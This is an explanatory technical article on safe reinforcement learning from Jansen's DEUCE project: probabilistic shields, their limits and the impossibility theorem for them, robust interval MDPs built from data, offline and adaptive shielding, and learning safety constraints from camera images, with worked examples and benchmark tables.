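Because the rule is relative, it can also produce odd results. If one action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any, for every δ above 0. If the safest action carries a 30% risk, a δ of 0.3 allows every action, even one that is certain to lead to disaster.

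A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, which is simple if the learning algorithm can accept one. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is too risky. This works with almost any algorithm, but it can distort what the agent learns. If the agent chooses "fast" and the shield substitutes "slow", the training software must credit the reward to "slow", or the agent will learn that driving fast is harmless.

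### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues compared a simple learner with and without a shield over 300 training games per maze. The learner received 10 points per dot and lost 1 per step. It gained 500 for clearing the maze and lost 500 if a ghost caught it.

| Maze and ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
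|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped most in the smallest maze. With three or four ghosts, looking ten moves ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. Computation for the largest maze took nearly six hours on a single processor core.

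In a simulated warehouse, where a forklift had to avoid other forklifts, the researchers shielded only the crossings nearest the exit. The share of successful runs rose from 16% with no shielded crossings to 31% with two and 71% with eight.

These were large improvements for 2018, but the comparison favours the shield because the shielded learner benefited from a model of how its opponents move, while the unshielded one had to discover the danger through penalties. The learner was also very basic, with three facts about the maze as its input, so the results are little guide to how much a stronger learner would gain.

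### Two small risks in a row

The δ rule checks one decision at a time, assuming the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose an agent must get through two stages. At each stage, a careful action fails with probability 0.02 and a bold one with probability 0.06. The limit on the overall probability of failure is 0.1, and δ is 0.3.

At the second stage, V is 0.02 and the bold action has Q = 0.06. Since 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018, which is below 0.02, the shield allows it. At the first stage, two careful actions give V = 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396. A bold action followed by a careful one gives Q = 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.02 = 0.0788. Since 0.3 × 0.0788 is about 0.024, which is below 0.0396, the shield allows the bold action here too.

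With one bold action, the total risk is 0.0788, which is within the limit. But an agent that takes two bold actions, both approved by the shield, fails with probability 1 − 0.94² = 0.1164.

Raising δ to 0.4 would block the bold action at the second stage and keep the agent within the limit. But it would also rule out being careful at the first stage and bold at the second, a policy with a risk of only 0.0788.

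Jansen and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a sequence of bad choices could violate the specification with high probability. The 2025 overview gives an example of the same problem with a similar shield, which allows an action if the lowest achievable risk after it stays below a fixed threshold. In the example, an agent has four steps, and at each it can take a 10% risk or none. The overall limit is 10%, but the shield allows the risk every time, so an agent that always takes it fails with probability 34%. Könighofer and colleagues accept this because the alternatives they consider are too restrictive. Permissive strategies like those of 2015 are hard to compute and can count earlier risks against the agent even after it has survived them.

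### Why no shield can do both

In the two-stage example, a shield could remember the first action and allow a bold second one only if the first was careful. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that memory does not solve the problem in general. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they constructed a small MDP in which no shield can both enforce the limit for every agent and leave every safe policy unchanged. Junges is a co-author but Jansen is not, and grants other than DEUCE funded the work.

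Their proof uses the example of a robot at a fork, where it is sent left or right at random with equal probability. Each corridor has one action that is perfectly safe and one that certainly causes a collision. The probability of a collision must not exceed 50%.

A policy that crashes the robot in only one of the two corridors is just within the limit, while a policy that crashes it in both exceeds the limit. Suppose the robot is in the left corridor and chooses to crash. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the safe policy that crashes only on the left. If the shield allows it, it must block a crash on the right to stop the policy that crashes in both corridors, and this interferes with the safe policy that crashes only on the right.

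The shield cannot distinguish these robots because it has no record of what the robot would have done in the other corridor. This problem does not arise with a limit of zero, because no safe policy ever takes an action that might cause a crash.

The theorem concerns shields that must work for any agent. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Le Court and colleagues (2025) get a strict guarantee during both training and use by adding information to the states of the MDP. Heck and colleagues describe this approach as training policies that account for their own safety budget.

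### Shields that give up one of the two guarantees

Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as safe as possible on every path it did not take. It adds up the extra risk from each choice, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice, and blocks any action that would push the total over the budget. In the two-stage example, the budget is 0.1 − 0.0396 = 0.0604. The first bold action uses 0.0392 and the second would use 0.94 × 0.04 = 0.0376, so the shield blocks the second. This shield never blocks a safe policy, but it doesn't always enforce the limit. At the fork, for example, it allows both crashes.

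A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken and allows a risk only after the agent has offset it with safer choices. It always enforces the limit, but at the fork it blocks both crashes.

A saturated shield also enforces the limit, but it cannot allow another policy without breaking the guarantee. At the fork, one saturated shield allows the crash on the left and another allows it on the right. Someone has to choose between them, and neither is better in general.

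Heck and colleagues can approximate a saturated shield but have no algorithm for computing one exactly. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of what the agent tried to do. They add each choice, together with the history that led to it, if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The log can come from earlier runs, or the shield can grow during use, as long as it changes only between runs. If it changed during a run, the same starting shield could allow the left crash in one run and the right crash in another.

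They tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management system and two drone deliveries. Some agents had learned to ignore safety, some had learned to prefer it, and others chose at random. In the table, the first figure is the risk of failure and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest achievable risk, rather than their ratio.

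| Task, agent and limit | No shield | Strict shield | Additive δ-shield | Built from a log | Built during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone task, ignores safety, 20% | 24% | 0%; 21% | 24%; 100% | 20%; 66% | 16%; 54% |
| Power management, ignores safety, 5% | 48% | 0%; 77% | 48%; 100% | 5%; 85% | 5%; 84% |
| Large drone task, ignores safety, 20% | 91% | 0%; 16% | 14%; 92% | 20%; 74% | 20%; 73% |
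| Small drone task, random, 20% | 96% | 0%; 72% | 5%; 84% | 0%; 72% | 0%; 72% |

In the first two rows, the δ-shield blocked nothing and left the agent over the limit, while the new shields kept the agent within it and were less restrictive than the strict shield. The δ-shield did better in the last two rows, but it did not guarantee staying within the limit. The original version of the δ rule behaved the same as the strict shield throughout, because every task had a policy with no risk. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the strict one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

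The shields built from experience have to store many histories, so they took up between 40 and 432 megabytes, compared with at most 14 for the simpler shields. The log in these tests covered a million steps, although in most cases about 40,000 gave nearly the full benefit. On the small drone task, the shield built during use handled about 700 decisions per second, compared with 2,700 for the strict one. It slowed to 300 when runs lasted 200 steps.

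A version that considers only the current state can need far less storage, but it often allows less. These drawbacks are manageable, but the largest model tested had only 87,000 states, so the tests don't show whether the method would work on a model as large as the Pac-Man one.

### When the agent cannot see everything

All these shields work only if the agent's state is known. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) extended strict shielding to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent gets only incomplete or noisy signals of the state.

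Their shield keeps a list of every state the agent could be in, given its actions and observations so far. When the robot's sensor reads "table ahead", the first stretch is more likely but the second is still possible, so the shield allows only actions that are safe in both. It allows an action only if, after any possible observation, the agent still has a way to avoid every bad state for certain and reach its goal with probability one.

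The designer doesn't need to know any transition probabilities, only which transitions are possible. If the aim is just to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen in reality, but it must not miss any that do. If the agent must also reach a goal, the list of transitions has to be exact, and the agent must keep trying every allowed action, since the shield prevents dead ends but doesn't direct the agent toward the goal. Even then, there is no limit on how long the agent may take to reach it.

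Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six small grid worlds, with tasks such as crossing a maze of traps or escaping a faster robot. They used Storm again and computed every shield within minutes. For REINFORCE, one of the five learning algorithms they tried, they counted violations over 5,000 episodes and averaged them across the six tasks:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
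|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem because the models were correct by design. The shield's effect on learning was less predictable. In the maze of traps, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the exit after about 47. In the escape task, the shield raised a random agent's success rate only from about 1% to 8% and barely helped the trained agent.

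In a two-player version of the game Snake, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) found in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained with a shield usually behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one. This was true in most of their experiments, even when the agents had been penalized for actions the shield blocked. An agent that never experiences a crash has little reason to avoid one. Carr and colleagues' agents may have done better because they could learn from their mistakes as the shield was phased out. They still had five violations, so a system that needs the guarantee has to keep the shield.

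### What the shield's designers say about its limits

According to the 2025 overview, a shield's guarantees, like other model-based proofs, hold only for the model. For example, a shield cannot ensure that a drone's camera recognises a building.

Size is another limit. According to the overview, current methods can handle up to billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Shields can also slow learning by keeping the agent from useful experience. In one of the overview's demonstrations, a simulated drone delivered a package in gusty wind. It learned faster and scored higher with shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk than with no shield or with a zero-risk shield, which made it fly all the way around a building.

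Researchers first applied shielded RL to computer games. They have only recently tried it in robotics and autonomous driving, and the overview calls these efforts "first steps". It lists several open questions, including how to obtain a reliable world model and how to maintain guarantees when the world changes.

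## How can safety be guaranteed when the environment is known only from data?

Jansen's group replaces each unknown probability with a range of values that very likely contains the true one, then proves safety for the worst values in that range. The guarantee can still fail if the data are misleading, but the researchers choose in advance the highest acceptable probability of this.

A proof based on a single estimate has no such protection. Suppose an engineer records 100 slow steps on the polished floor, where each slow step has a 1% chance of causing a collision. There is a 37% chance that the record contains no collisions. If the engineer then enters a collision probability of zero, a model checker will prove that the robot never collides, although it will collide on 5.8% of crossings. DEUCE's work on uncertain knowledge addresses this problem.

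### Chance and ignorance

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, illustrate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a drone of uncertain mass flying in wind. Weather records show how likely each gust is, but the mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Their method therefore uses probabilities for the wind but assumes the worst case for the mass.

A robust MDP applies the same idea to transition probabilities by giving each action a set of possible probabilities. Researchers analyse it as a game in which the agent picks an action, then an imaginary opponent called nature picks the probabilities in the set that are worst for the agent. In an interval MDP, the simplest common kind, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, and the probabilities nature picks for each action must add up to 1.

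Suppose that when the robot drives fast, it advances with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95, slips with a probability between 0.03 and 0.13, and collides with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. In the worst case, the collision probability is 0.05. Slipping is the next worst outcome, because the robot must attempt the same stretch again, but its probability can then be at most 0.10, since the probability of advancing is at least 0.85. The robot therefore clears a stretch with probability 0.85/0.90 and collides on 15.8% of three-stretch crossings. In the best case it collides on 3.1%, compared with 6.4% under the exact table.

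A model checker makes this allocation for every state and action each time it updates the risks. Storm and PRISM can both do this, and the calculation is efficient for intervals.

### From data to an interval

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get their intervals from Hoeffding's inequality. If someone has tried an action N times, the true probability of an outcome lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2N) of its observed frequency, except with probability at most δ. Suppose that 5% of the tries ended in a crash, and take δ = 0.01:

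| Samples | Half-width | Upper bound on crash probability | Under a risk limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.163 | 0.213 | Blocked |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.101 | Blocked |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.066 | Allowed |

The estimated risk is the same in every row, so the verdict depends only on the amount of data. Halving the width takes four times as many samples.

All the intervals in a model must be right at once, so Galesloot and colleagues divide the permitted error probability among the transitions. This widens the intervals surprisingly little. With a million transitions and a total error probability of 0.1, each transition gets a δ of one in ten million, but the half-width after 10,000 samples grows only from 0.016 to 0.029. A bigger problem is that N is the number of tries of one action in one state, so a model with many states needs a great deal of data.

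Hoeffding's inequality also requires far more data than necessary when events are rare. In the original room, the robot meets its 1% limit if slow driving causes a collision on no more than about 0.17% of steps. If the observed rate is 0.1%, confirming this takes more than five million slow steps with Hoeffding's inequality, but about 23,000 with an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes. Galesloot and colleagues chose the inequality for its simplicity and note that other methods may give tighter intervals.

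### A shield built from old records

Their paper, which DEUCE partly funded, is about offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset because new trials would be too costly or dangerous. The data come from an existing policy, called the baseline. Safe policy improvement means computing a new policy that, with high probability, performs at least as well as the baseline, within a small tolerance.

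"Safe" here refers to reward, which may be unrelated to collisions. A standard algorithm, SPIBB, copies the baseline where data is scarce and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the baseline drives fast 60% of the time, drives slowly 30% of the time and reverses 10% of the time, and only reversing has too few records to judge. SPIBB keeps reversing at 10%. It gives the other 90% to fast driving, which loses fewer points than slow driving under the original rewards, so the new policy earns more reward but also crashes more often.

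Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, which they build in three steps:

1. Turn the dataset into an interval MDP that contains the true probabilities with at least 90% confidence.
2. Mark the unsafe states and the target states.
3. For each action, use Storm to calculate the worst-case probability of failing to reach a target safely, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Allow the action if this is below a limit θ.

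The shield also corrects the baseline by dividing the probability of any blocked action equally among the allowed ones. If it blocks fast driving but allows the other two actions, the probability of slow driving rises to 60% and that of reversing to 40%. SPIBB can then improve the baseline using only the allowed actions.

The main theorem states that, with at least 90% confidence, every action the shield allows has a true failure probability of at most θ if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It relies on three assumptions:

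- The designer knows which states are unsafe.
- The designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. If the dog is missing from that list, no amount of data on wheel slips will add it.
- Every state has at least one action that passes the test.

The third assumption is hard to meet with little data. If no action passes, the software falls back on the action closest to the limit and any others almost as safe, and the theorem does not cover this fallback. In the paper's Pac-Man benchmark, θ is 1%. An action that might get Pac-Man caught on the next move can pass only if the records include more than 26,000 attempts at that action in the same state, so the software probably used the fallback often.

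Like the δ rule, this shield ignores risks the agent has already taken. Galesloot and colleagues designed it this way to keep the calculation manageable. They call a policy "θ-safe" if it uses only allowed actions, but such a policy's overall probability of failure can still be well above θ.

### Four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues tested SPIBB and DUIPI, an algorithm that penalizes actions with uncertain values. They ran each algorithm with and without a shield, repeated each experiment 1,000 times, and reported the average reward across all runs and across the ten worst.

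| Benchmark | States | Limit θ | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated worlds with five traps | 50 | 20% | Average slightly below zero with little data, but better than without a shield |
| Boat near a waterfall | 26 | 20% | Average stayed above zero |
| Frozen lake with holes | 64 | 20% | Almost no policies with negative reward |
| Pac-Man with two ghosts | 117,649 | 1% | Ten worst runs beat the unshielded average at every dataset size |

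The shield helped most when data were scarce, and the two versions usually converged as the dataset grew. On the frozen lake, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal. In some benchmarks, the corrected baseline got worse with more data because the intervals narrowed and more actions, including some poor ones, passed the fixed limit.

These results are good evidence that the shield improves rewards, but weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers inferred safety from reward. Only unsafe states carry a penalty, so a negative average reward proves that a policy sometimes enters one. But a policy can enter unsafe states and still have a positive average.

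### Keeping track of the risk already taken

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) also builds a shield from intervals, but this shield does account for past risk. The paper comes from Manchester, Aachen, Oxford and Imperial College London, outside Jansen's group, but its second author, Thom Badings, was a doctoral candidate at Radboud and presented joint work with Jansen in the talk *Dependable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*.

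Their shield gives the agent a budget for the total probability of failure. In the two-stage example, suppose the limit is 0.1, and a careful action fails with probability 0.02 and a bold one with 0.06. A bold first action uses 0.06 of the budget. The remaining 0.04 must cover the 94% of runs that survive, so each of them has a budget of 0.04/0.94, or about 0.043, which is too little for a second bold action. After a careful first action, the budget would be about 0.082, so the agent could be bold at the second stage.

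The agent must also declare in advance how it divides the budget among the possible next states. At the fork with two corridors, for example, it has to assign the permission to crash before it learns which corridor it will enter. This extra information lets the method avoid the conflict in Heck and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, their shield allows exactly the policies that meet the limit in the worst case of the robust MDP. With high confidence, those policies also meet it in the true environment. While data are scarce, the shield may still block policies that are actually safe. The shield's guarantee is stronger than the one from Galesloot and colleagues, but it requires an agent that can manage a budget.

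### Learning the shield on the job

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with no data instead of a fixed dataset, and the software recalculates the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. Jansen and Galesloot, who is in his group, wrote the paper with three researchers at Aalborg University, and DEUCE partly funded the work.

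A cautious shield blocks untested actions because their intervals are wide, so the agent may never gather the data that would narrow them. One remedy is to judge actions by the best case instead of the worst. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks it, while an optimistic shield allows it. Brorholt and colleagues also let the agent ignore the shield and act at random on 5% of its steps, so the shield cannot guarantee safety during training. Their default method for calculating intervals narrows them faster than Hoeffding's inequality does, but it also gives no guarantee from a finite amount of data.

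They tested the method in five simulated environments, with 100 repetitions each. In one, the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. The final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and about 4% with the default shield. In another, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one whose dangers lay far ahead. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended badly. With 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and no episodes ended badly.

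Robust shields were not always safer than optimistic ones. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. The robust shield then kept it on that route, because better alternatives had wider intervals and looked riskier.

### Positions and speeds

A drone's position and speed are continuous, so Badings and colleagues divide the possible values into regions and treat each region as one state of an interval MDP. Each action steers the drone towards a chosen region.

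To estimate the probability that the drone reaches a given region, they draw samples of the wind. For each sample, they calculate a box that contains every place the drone could end up, whatever its mass. If 700 of 1,000 boxes lie entirely inside the region and 800 at least touch it, the probability of landing there is roughly between 0.7 and 0.8. They widen this interval to allow for sampling error. They then compute the policy with the best worst-case performance and convert it into a controller for the original drone. A theorem guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the controller succeeds with at least the calculated probability.

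The method requires only independent samples of the wind, not knowledge of its distribution. CORDIS also lists a 2023 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* on this problem of unknown noise. That line of work assumed that quantities such as the drone's mass were known exactly, and *Probabilities Are Not Enough* removed this assumption.

In a simulated test with 480 regions and 20,000 noise samples, the drone had to travel a set distance without going too fast. The researchers almost eliminated the wind to isolate the effect of the unknown mass. Their controllers met the guaranteed success rate from every starting state, even at the extreme masses. At those extremes, controllers that assumed a mass of 1 kg fell below the guaranteed rate for 6% of starting states.

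Computing power soon becomes a problem. For a five-room heating system, the largest model had 82 million transitions and took eight minutes, even though the researchers handled each room separately and treated its neighbours as an unknown disturbance. Without this step, even a two-room version ran out of memory. The theory also covers only systems with linear equations of motion.

The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023 and is on DEUCE's publication list. However, the preprint came out before the grant began, and the acknowledgements name Dutch and British funders instead of the ERC.

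### When a measurement is worth its cost

An agent can sometimes use up resources to reduce its uncertainty. Jansen's research group, LAVA Lab, gives the example of a drone that has to decide how often to use GPS, which drains its battery. In *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023) study this choice when the transition probabilities are also uncertain. DEUCE partly funded the paper, which AAAI published in 2024.

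Their planner first chooses a movement as if the exact state will be visible after the next step, which makes the calculation much faster. It then compares the expected reward with and without a measurement and measures if the gain covers the cost.

Greater uncertainty sometimes leads an agent to measure less. Suppose an agent is in either a lucky or an unlucky state and can't tell which. A risky action earns one point in the lucky state and loses one in the unlucky state, a safe action earns nothing, and measuring the state deducts 0.2 points. If the chance of bad luck could be as high as 90%, a robust agent plans for 90%. Measuring would then gain only 0.1 points on average, less than the deduction, so the agent takes the safe action without measuring. If the true chance is 50%, measuring first would have earned an average of 0.3 points after the deduction.

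Krale and colleagues therefore let the agent take extra measurements when these would be worthwhile under a less pessimistic model, without changing its movements. They prove that this lowers the agent's score by at most the penalty for one measurement per step. In a simulated drone task with 39,204 states, too many for earlier robust methods, their planners reached the goal more often than simpler ones but measured more. Once measurement penalties were subtracted, a simpler pessimistic planner scored slightly higher, and the extra measurements made no significant difference. The method also assumes that each measurement reveals the exact state.

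### Wind or a dented blade

When an agent has both uncertain probabilities and an incomplete view of the state, researchers use a robust POMDP. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, showed that earlier papers on these models had been solving different problems. The models can be treated as a game against nature, which chooses the uncertain probabilities, and the problem changes depending on whether nature must keep its first choice. For example, a dented blade makes a drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while the effect of the wind can change at every step.

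For ordinary interval MDPs with the usual reward objectives, the worst case is the same whether nature fixes the unknown probabilities once or can change them at each step. Bovy and colleagues proved that the two cases can differ in a robust POMDP, where it can also matter whether nature chooses before or after seeing the agent's action. A guarantee that assumes a fixed unknown, such as a dented blade, may therefore fail when the unknown varies, as wind does. The opposite mistake is safer, since a nature that can change the probabilities can also keep them fixed. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Bovy and colleagues also proved that the game between agent and nature has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone.

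### Learning from camera images

There are too many possible images for any of these models to list. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) use neural networks instead. They support their method, Safe SLAC, with experiments rather than a proof. The work appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023.

One network compresses a sequence of 64 × 64 colour images into a short list of numbers and learns to predict the next image, the reward and any safety violation. Two others estimate the future reward and violations for each action. The agent maximises reward minus a penalty for violations. The penalty rises when an episode exceeds its violation budget and falls when it doesn't, so the designer sets a budget instead of guessing the penalty.

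Hogewind and colleagues tested their agent on six simulated robot tasks, each with a budget of 25 violations per episode and three random seeds. The agent learned to stay within the budget on every task except one with a four-legged robot, where it went slightly over. Tripling the speed at which the penalty adapts made that robot safer but reduced its reward. In a box-pushing task, the agent was safe but made little progress because the box blocked its camera. On one task, a million training steps took 10 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns from images.

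The budget limits only the average number of violations per episode. An agent that commits none in half its episodes and 50 in each of the others exactly meets a budget of 25. The agent also learns what counts as a violation by committing some.
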